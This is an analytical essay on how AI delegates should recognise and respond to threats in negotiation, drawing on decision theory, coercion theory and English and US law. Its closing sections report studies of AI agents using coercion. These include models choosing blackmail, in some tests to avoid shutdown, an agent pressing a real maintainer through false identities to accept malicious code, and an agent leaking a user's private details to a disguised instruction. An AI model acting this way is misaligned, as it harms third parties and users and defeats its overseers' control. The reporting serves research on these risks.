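In the lane example, Bob does better by refusing than by giving in only if refusal stops more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent, of the threats he would otherwise receive. Refusal stops a threat only if Ann looks at his delegate before she binds hers, reads it correctly and believes that Bob won't overrule it. If each of these happens nine times in ten, independently of the others, refusal stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of threats. If each happens eight times in ten, it stops about 51 per cent, and Bob would do better to give in.

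Bob controls some of this. He can publish his delegate's policy early, let outsiders test it and give up the power to override it. He can also choose a delegate that many others use, so that a threatener who can't identify him still expects refusal. But he can't make Ann wait, and a threatener who has already committed herself won't respond to anything he publishes. If he expects to meet many such threateners, he needs protection for when refusal fails, such as a surrogate goal.

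The share of threats that refusal has to stop also depends on the stakes. For threats like the blackmail letter it is 99.9 per cent, so each of the three conditions has to hold almost without exception. A delegate that refuses everything is therefore easiest to justify in ordinary commercial disputes, where a failed threat costs a few times as much as giving in.

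## Can a delegate tell a threat from a warning, a penalty or a hard bargain?

Bob's delegate can refuse only the threats it recognises, and refusing everything that sounds like a threat would do harm even where it worked. In the lane example, once Ann knows that Bob ignores all threats, she can no longer hold him to sharing the upkeep of a stretch they both use, which looks like a fair arrangement.

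Ann could instead ask Bob to sign a contract that charges him if he stops contributing. She would still be announcing the charge to influence him. A delegate that ignored every penalty announced for that purpose would also ignore late fees and court judgments, so nobody could safely sign a contract with it. Bob needs a delegate that refuses to pay off a smear campaign but still pays late fees.

### Four tests and five cases

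Under Gauthier's condition, an act is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than letting the matter drop. A delegate could instead check whether the other side would do the same with no hope of influencing anyone, whether the act would leave the target worse off than some baseline, or whether the act is wrong in itself. In the table, "yes" means that the announcement is a threat under that test.

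| | Costs more than letting the matter drop | Done only to influence somebody | Leaves the target worse off than it ought to be | Wrong in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking away from a deal | Only if the deal was worth having | Only if the deal was worth having | No | No |
| Going on strike | Yes | Yes | No, if the strike is lawful | No, if the strike is lawful |
| Evicting a tenant for unpaid rent | Usually not | No | No | No |
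| Imposing a fine | Sometimes | Yes | No, if the target broke a valid rule | No, if the body has the authority |
| Publishing damaging but true information | Rarely | Yes, for a blackmailer | Disputed | Rarely |

The cost test gives odd results. It counts a strike as a threat because strikers lose wages. A buyer who would gain 10 at the asking price gives up that gain if she walks away in the hope of a lower price, so the test counts walking away as a threat unless she has a better offer elsewhere. But it usually doesn't count blackmail as a threat, because the blackmailer, like a ransomware gang, loses almost nothing by publishing. Gauthier wanted to know when it is irrational to carry out a threat, and his condition works well for that, but he didn't mean it to show when it is unwise to give in.

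Whether the act is done only to influence somebody matters more to a delegate that refuses threats, because refusal can deter only people who expect to gain from the target's fear. A landlord would replace a non-paying tenant even if the tenant had no way of finding the money, so refusing to give in to an eviction notice deters nobody. A blackmailer has no reason to publish except to make people pay, so refusing to pay can deter blackmail.

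However, this test puts strikes and fines in the same class as blackmail. A city fines drivers for blocking a fire hydrant because it wants the hydrant kept clear. One driver who ignores the fine won't persuade the city to stop fining people, and the city can go to court for the money. So the test identifies demands that refusal could deter in principle, but refusal may not deter many of them in practice.

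Ann can also get around the test by sending a delegate built to prefer letting the lane decay over maintaining it alone. The delegate can truthfully tell Bob that it would let the lane decay whatever he thought about it. Sending an employee with no authority to discuss terms could have a similar effect. Bob would have to work out why Ann chose that delegate, but he may know nothing else about her.

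### Worse off than what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* shows that the wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat, since "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual test compares the outcome the target likes less with a baseline. People who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. People who decline a holiday package normally get no holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer. A buyer who says she will walk away is also making an offer.

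Nozick described the baseline in 1969 as the normal, natural or expected course of events. His best-known example shows that this can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. An owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer under the first meaning but a threat under the second, and most people would say that the slave acts under coercion. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target prefers.

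The philosopher Michael Gorr went further and wanted the target's preferences to always determine whether a proposal is a threat. An employer who proposes to fire a shirker would then be coercing him, since workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. So would a power company that cuts off people who don't pay, since customers would prefer free electricity. A delegate that followed Gorr's rule would treat almost every price as a threat.

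The choice of baseline matters in ordinary trade because a delegate may use past dealings. Suppose a supplier has charged 10 for years and now wants 12. The buyer is worse off than before, but a merchant who raises his prices is only making a poorer offer, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued (summarised in the course handout *Coercion*, 2026). If the old contract has run out, the buyer has no claim to the old price.

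Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the standard defence of a baseline set by what ought to happen. He counted a proposal as a threat if refusing would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, often because the other side would violate its rights. The threat coerces only if the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. The threat of a beating might excuse someone for signing a contract, but perhaps not for committing a murder. By this baseline, a lawful strike, an eviction for unpaid rent and a valid fine aren't threats. Blackmail is harder to classify, because it is unclear that anyone has a right to keep a damaging truth quiet, especially evidence of a crime.

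David Zimmerman added a case that a delegate could easily misread. An employer offers a destitute man on an island a wage that barely keeps him alive. The job is better than starving, so it looks like an ordinary offer. But the employer has prevented anyone from building boats, and otherwise the man could have left for better work. Zimmerman considered this offer coercive. Similarly, a software company might make it impossible for customers to export their data and then triple its price. Paying is better than losing the data, but customers face that choice only because the company blocked exports.

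### What courts look at

English law identifies blackmail by examining the demand. The Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand made with menaces. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that she has reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes Lord Atkin as saying that a person often has to justify "not the threat, but the demand". A shopkeeper who tells a thief to return the goods or face the police is asking for his own property, but someone who demands £10,000 to keep quiet about an affair has no claim to the money, even if she is free to tell the story. The US Hobbs Act defines extortion as obtaining property, with the owner's consent, through the wrongful use of force or fear, and also covers officials who abuse their position.

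The civil law also lets people escape contracts they signed under duress. They have to show that the other side's pressure was illegitimate and caused them to sign and, if the pressure was economic, that they had no reasonable alternative. A threat to break a contract can count as illegitimate pressure. It is much harder to decide when a threat to do something lawful counts. The leading English decision on that question is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021).

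Times Travel was a travel agent in Birmingham that sold almost nothing except tickets on the airline's flights to Pakistan. No other airline flew there directly from Britain. Several agents claimed the airline owed them commission. In September 2012, the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end the relationship the following month. The contract allowed it to do both. A week after the cut, the airline offered to restore the tickets under a new contract if Times Travel gave up its claims. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the claims were worth about £1.1 million. The airline refused to let one of Times Travel's directors take a draft away to get legal advice. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business, and it later sued.

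All five judges held that Times Travel was bound by the contract, but they disagreed about why. Lord Burrows would have set it aside if the airline had deliberately made Times Travel more vulnerable and had not honestly believed it had a defence to Times Travel's claims. The trial judge had found that the airline did believe this, so Lord Burrows upheld the contract. Lord Hodge, writing for the other four, thought even such dishonesty would not have been enough on its own to set the contract aside. English law lets a monopolist demand whatever price it likes for a new contract, and he saw no difference in principle if the price was giving up a claim.

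He found two situations in which English courts had accepted that lawful pressure was duress. In one, somebody used knowledge of a crime for private gain, as when a bank in the 1860s got a father to take on his son's debt by hinting that it would otherwise prosecute the son for forgery. In the other, somebody who already faced a legal claim used reprehensible means to trap the claimant into dropping it. In a 2012 case, for example, shipowners broke their contract by hiring out the ship to someone else, then promised the customer a replacement and full compensation. When the customer had run out of time, they refused to supply the replacement unless the customer gave up its claims.

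Lord Hodge's version gives less protection but is easier to apply, because a court can establish that assurances were broken more easily than what a company believed. He noted that firms often go into disputes without a clear idea of their rights, so bad faith would be very difficult to prove. He also welcomed an Australian textbook's suggestion that threats to publish information or spread rumours about a company might be found illegitimate more readily than commercial threats. If Ann and Bob were firms, her threat to stop maintaining the lane would probably count as hard bargaining in England, but her threat of a smear campaign would not.

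Whether a threat is legally improper depends on the country. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of contract law treats three kinds of threat as improper: a threat of criminal prosecution, a bad-faith threat to sue, and a threat that breaches the duty of fair dealing under an existing contract. English law has no general duty of fair dealing, so a delegate that negotiates across borders needs to know which country's law governs the deal.

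### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose a delegate handles a delivery firm's bills and receives a notice that a lender will repossess a van on Friday unless the firm pays £2,000. Ignoring the notice will cost the firm £20,000 in lost work if it is real and nothing if it is a bluff. Paying is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that the notice is real is above 10 per cent.

But fraudsters may learn that the firm pays. If each payment to a fraudster attracts four more bogus notices, and the delegate pays those too, falling for a bluff costs £10,000 instead of £2,000. Paying is then the better policy only if more than 36 per cent of such notices are real.

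However, the delegate can check a notice by contacting the lender through the details in the loan agreement, and the loan account will show whether the firm has missed a payment. If checking costs £50 and one notice in ten is real, checking every notice and paying only the real ones costs the firm £250 on average, compared with £2,000 for either always paying or never paying.

Bob has a harder problem, because no lender can tell him what Ann can afford. Suppose maintaining the lane alone would ruin some of the Anns he might deal with. These Anns are warning him, and his refusal won't change what they do. If he gives in to every Ann, he gets 8. If he refuses every Ann, he gets 3 from one who can't afford the upkeep and at best 10 from one who can. Once more than two in seven can't afford it, refusing them all is the worse policy, even if it deters every real threat. But if he gives in to every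 Ann who says she can't afford it, they will all say so. He would have to ask for evidence, such as a contractor's quote and her accounts.

The law sometimes lets a party recover what it gave up under pressure. The customer in the shipping case accepted the owners' terms under protest, and arbitrators later set its waiver aside, but Times Travel's waiver stood. A delegate that gives in because it has no alternative should therefore state its protest and keep a record of what the other side promised, though it can't count on getting the money back.

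### What a delegate can find out while it bargains

To apply the cost test or the influence test, a delegate has to know the other side's payoffs or motives, which the other side has good reason to misrepresent. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* cites a similar objection to Schelling's definition, that it "requires us to know the threatener's true intentions". A published tariff, or a landlord's record of evicting every tenant who falls two months behind, suggests that the consequence would follow whether or not it frightened this target. But a consistent record isn't proof, because an extortionist who always carries out her threats has one too.

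*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls baseline accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. The target's delegate can see much of that situation, including the contract, the rent account, the unpaid invoices and the other offers. It can also tell from the message itself that some threatened acts are wrongful, such as violence, lies about the principal or a breach of contract.

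A delegate could therefore start, as courts do, by checking whether the demand is justified. If its principal owes the money, the delegate should pay, however threatening the letter sounds, or dispute the amount in the usual way. It should also check who sent the demand. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* treats laws as threats in the broadest sense, which are legitimate only if they come from somebody with the authority to make them. A delegate can look up, for example, whether a parking ticket really came from the city.

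If the principal doesn't owe what the other side wants, the delegate can look at what the other side says it will do. If it would only stop dealing with the principal, the delegate can treat the demand as a hard bargain and compare it with the alternatives. This covers the buyer who walks away, the union where the law protects strikes, and Ann, who proposes to stop her own work on the lane. Bob's delegate would then ask whether sharing the upkeep is reasonable, and would no longer refuse just because Ann had made a threat. If the other side proposes to go out of its way to hurt the principal, as a blackmailer does, the delegate should apply its policy on threats.

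This procedure would have misjudged the airline's demand if Zimmerman and Lord Burrows are right that it matters how the target became so vulnerable. The delegate can also ask whether the other side broke a promise or blocked an alternative shortly before making its demand. The delegate would then find the airline's ticket cut, but it still couldn't tell whether the airline believed it owed the commission.

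Detecting threats was probably easier in the surrogate-goal experiment than this. The models there had to spot threats to burn money, which firms almost never do except to carry out a threat, whereas firms end contracts and raise prices every day for ordinary business reasons. Opponents will also adapt to the procedure. An extortionist who knows that a delegate pays what its principal owes will send a false invoice instead of a threat, so the delegate has to check invoices at least as carefully as threats.

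## How current AI agents use threats and respond to them

The language model behind a delegate has habits in how it makes and responds to threats before a builder gives it a threat policy. Where its instructions leave room, it may threaten readily or refuse to, and it may yield to threats or hold firm. Researchers have begun to measure these habits, mostly in simulations. Because they also wrote the models' instructions, each result reflects both the model's own tendencies and the effects of its prompt.

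### A nuclear crisis in which nobody conceded

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had pairs of AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a crisis over territory. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

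Every turn, each side assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, declared what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The two sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Afterwards each could see what the other had declared and done. Payne could therefore measure how often each side's actions matched its words, which is what Bob would like to know about Ann.

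GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had declared 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. When their actions differed from their declarations, GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, while Claude more often did more. At low stakes Claude's actions matched its words 84 per cent of the time, but most of its nuclear-level actions were more aggressive than it had declared.

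The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). In 77 cases, or 27 per cent, the opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn. Some of those opponents might have stepped down anyway, so the true success rate may be lower. Even if Ann's threats worked 27 per cent of the time, she would average about 4.2 by threatening and 6 by leaving Bob alone. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, and opponents' private reasoning shows that they learned to take them less seriously.

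Using nuclear weapons worked even less well. According to Payne's main text, 18 per cent of opponents then de-escalated, while a separate count in an appendix gives 4 cases out of 28. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time.

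The rules of the game explain at least part of this apparent built-in refusal to yield. Territory moved towards whichever side had acted more aggressively, and a side that got five points ahead won outright. In one scenario, the leader was told that allies would defect if he appeared weak. In another, he was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A model that followed its brief therefore had little reason to concede anything.

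The differences between models are harder to attribute to the rules. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini threatened each other's cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went further than warning that they might consider nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward harmless answers, but acknowledges that nobody outside the company can confirm this.

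That restraint depended on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold, but on the next turn GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. The games with deadlines also had more alarming storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Still, a principal who tests a delegate only in negotiations without a deadline may learn little about how it behaves an hour before a contract expires.

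Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible but responded to them by escalating. They reached nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Payne also built in accidents that occasionally made a nuclear-level action more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Ann's delegate could make the same kind of error if it misread its instructions and did more damage than she had authorised, and Bob's delegate would have no way to tell that from malice.

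With only 21 games, Payne himself claims no more than the main patterns, and the developers have since released newer models.

### Coercing someone into a meeting

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied a task closer to a delegate's ordinary work. Two AI assistants, each acting for a team leader in the same organisation, had to agree on a time for a one-hour meeting. Each saw only its own principal's calendar. Each principal's preferred slot clashed with something in the other's calendar, and exactly one slot suited both. In one case, Ann wanted 11:00, Bob wanted 13:00, and the only time both were free was 9:00.

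The second assistant always had instructions to put forward its principal's preferred slot and represent the principal honestly. The first assistant had either the same instructions or orders to win its principal's favourite slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. When ordered to coerce, it could file a permanent bad review of the other principal, visible to that person's managers. It could also report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended.

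The researchers gave the first assistant a score of 1 for its principal's favourite slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. They ran about 2,000 or more negotiations under each set of instructions.

| How the first assistant bargained | Favourite slot | Acceptable slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
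| By persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| By deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| By coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The first assistant got its favourite slot 20 times as often with coercion as with honest bargaining, but it was only 0.03 better off on average because so many negotiations collapsed. The study didn't score the second assistant, but on the same scale its average would have fallen from just under 0.5 to about 0.01.

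The targets differed widely around this average. Google's Gemma 4 gave up the favourite slot in 79 per cent of the coercion runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 73 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 13 per cent. Like Ann on the lane, the first assistant has a safe outcome that scores halfway between its best and its worst, so coercion beats playing safe on average when the target gives in more than half the time. Coercion did much better than playing safe against Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and much worse against Sonnet 4.6. On these figures, it would lose its advantage once more than about two fifths of targets behaved like Sonnet 4.6 and the rest like the other two models.

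The targets all had the same instructions, so the gap between them comes from the models. Sonnet 4.6 also became less accommodating under coercion. It offered the slot that suited both sides in every honest negotiation and in 94 per cent of those where the other side used persuasion, but in only 27 per cent where the other side used coercion.

The failure of 44.7 per cent of coercive negotiations is partly due to the experiment's design. The coercing assistant had instructions not to concede, and a mistake in the set-up ended its negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12. This limit cut short every negotiation that failed, so some targets might have given in later. A delegate that was free to back down would also have lost fewer meetings.

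Because the agents were ordered to coerce, the tests show which models refuse to make threats, but not which would make them on their own initiative. Smith and colleagues also ran tests in which an agent tried to get a faulty proposal past an automated reviewer. Across all the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, although both were instructed to. In the reviewer tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. The Claude models' reluctance fits the considerate treatment of other parties that Anthropic's constitution calls for, though the experiment can't show that the constitution caused it. A principal who wanted a delegate that makes threats would probably struggle to get one from those models by prompting alone.

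The reviewers' explanations were a poor guide to the effect of a threat. When they turned down a threatening agent, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77 per cent of the time. When they approved a proposal after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggested that the threatening agent's arguments may have persuaded the reviewer, or may have given it a respectable reason to back down. If the second explanation is right, Bob can't tell whether threats work on his delegate by reading its reasons for agreeing. He would have to run the same negotiation with and without the threat and compare the results.

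### Pressure that falls short of a threat

Delegates will often face pressure that involves no threat. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained for a user against an institution and varied the institution's tactics. Urgent language and claims of authority made no detectable difference to how often the agents breached their duties to the user, for example by revealing private details. Instructions that the institution disguised as an automated compliance check raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points. One model responded to such a message by handing over its user's passport number and home address.

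Hard bargaining also left users worse off, as very low offers reduced the agents' success rate by 7 points and stonewalling reduced it by 9. When an institution stonewalled, the agents could always take the matter further, but they did so only 56 per cent of the time. Using a complaints procedure after an institution refuses to change its position is the sort of pressure that a court would call legitimate, and an agent that neglects it gives up leverage its principal is entitled to use. Training a delegate to avoid coercion could make this worse if the delegate learned to avoid all pressure.

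In the buyer and seller negotiations of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several models bluffed by inventing alternative offers, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often. In the deal worth 100, Ann would raise her share under Nash's formula from 50 to 60 if she convinced Bob that someone else had offered her 40. This bluff wouldn't threaten Bob with any harm, so a delegate that checks only for threats would miss it. The delegate would have to ask for evidence of the other offer, as it would for Ann's claim that she can't afford the upkeep.

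The same study found that models seldom tried to learn what the other side wanted. Active listening and sympathetic questions made up 30 per cent of the strategies human negotiators used, but less than 5 per cent of those any model used. A bargainer who doesn't ask questions is more likely to make a threat that has little force, such as threatening to block a neighbour's access to the public road when the neighbour has another route.

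### Blackmail in the office

In 2025 Anthropic tested how AI agents behave when something stands in the way of their goals. It placed 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic itself, in staged corporate settings. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider in the test were at least sometimes willing to do harm. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Smith and colleagues write that in some tests the models used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

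These models acted to protect a goal the researchers had assigned them, or to keep running, and weren't bargaining for anyone. Anthropic compared them to a trusted employee who turns against the company. Ann's delegate, by contrast, would threaten Bob because Ann had decided that it should, or at least had not forbidden it, and she would get the gains. The blackmail tests are therefore weak evidence about whether delegates make good or bad threats on a principal's behalf.

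The tests do raise the possibility that a delegate will make threats its principal never wanted. Like the models in the tests, Ann's delegate has an assigned goal, closing a deal, and Bob's refusal is an obstacle to it. If Ann gives the delegate access to her correspondence and it finds something embarrassing about Bob there, it also has the same kind of opportunity to threaten him. She could reduce the risk by giving it only the documents it needs for the negotiation and by telling it that leaving without a deal is acceptable.

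It is much less clear how often this would happen in real use. Anthropic built scenarios in which harmful acts served the model's goal, so the results show what models may do when they have few other options. In its summary, the company wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues, who didn't control for this in their own work, pointed out that it could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better because its training rewarded good behaviour, or more recklessly because it assumes that nothing real is at stake.

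The closest evidence on later models comes from Smith and colleagues, who found that Claude models almost never threatened anyone when explicitly ordered to. But an explicit order makes the coercion obvious. A model that refuses every such order could still drift into blackmail during a long task, when it is focused only on the goal and nobody has mentioned coercion.

### Pressure on a real person

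The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of this drift in the summer of 2026. It had run two cybersecurity challenges 122 times with agents built on several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, some of them targeting real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

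In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. According to Scientific American, it had first researched the project's maintainers. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. AISI reported that the attempts failed and that, to its knowledge, nobody was harmed.

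Like the models in the blackmail tests, this model was pursuing an assigned goal, and it chose to pressure the maintainer through false identities because that would help. Its task had nothing to do with negotiation, and it had no principal who stood to gain from the maintainer's consent. Such pressure isn't necessarily a threat in Gauthier's sense.

It is uncertain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with a real person, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the episode is weaker evidence that it is willing to manipulate people. But a delegate that mistakes a real negotiation for a simulation can do as much damage as one that knows the negotiation is real. The count of 17 out of 19 also needs some care, because it depends partly on how many of the 122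 runs each model had.

### Design choices with evidence and without it

The scheduling test showed that the choice of model matters a great deal for a principal who wants a delegate that doesn't yield. But apart from the bad review, the target in that test lost nothing by refusing, because the researchers' scale rated an unfavorable slot no higher than no meeting. On the lane, Bob loses 5 by refusing a threat that Ann carries out. These runs don't show how firm Sonnet 4.6 would be with that much at stake.

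A builder deciding what a delegate may do to the other side should worry about lies at least as much as threats. Deception worked far better than coercion in the scheduling test. If a firm trains a delegate only to get better deals, the training will probably reward deception first, and banning only threats would still allow the more effective tactic.

Payne's models did not always act as they had announced, which is a reason to inspect a delegate instead of relying on its announcements. Payne also cites survey experiments which suggest that people find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because humans then have less control. This partly supports the idea that using a delegate makes a threat more believable, but the respondents were judging machines that would carry out a fixed order, and a language model might not follow through.

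The case for threat-resistant delegates depends on refusal deterring threats, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. The coercing assistants had orders to coerce anyone they met, so they couldn't have responded to a firm target by bargaining honestly. Payne's models could learn from each other's past behaviour but couldn't read each other's instructions. A better test would show assistants a record of how their target had answered earlier threats, let them choose their own tactics, and count how many still chose coercion against a target like Sonnet 4.6. If most switched to honest bargaining, refusal would have worked as a deterrent, but if they threatened anyway, the result would favour the symmetry objection.

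The experiments also did not test whether a delegate will carry out a failed threat at a loss to its principal, the point on which Gauthier's 1984 and 1994 theories disagree. The first assistant lost nothing on the researchers' scale by filing a bad review. Nuclear strikes in Payne's game wore down both sides' forces, but they could also win territory, so a model might strike because it expected to gain. To separate the two theories, researchers would need a case like Ann's, in which the delegate can only lose by following through, and would have to vary whether earlier threats had already gained enough to make up for the loss.

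The more refined policies are almost untested. None of these studies included a delegate that gave in at random but rarely enough to make threats unprofitable, or one that offered the other side a safe Pareto improvement. In the surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models at first gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, but no threatener could choose what to threaten.

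There is also little evidence on whether models can tell a threat from a warning or a hard bargain. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond on how language models distinguish threats from offers. Its results would matter to anyone building a delegate that refuses to give in to threats.
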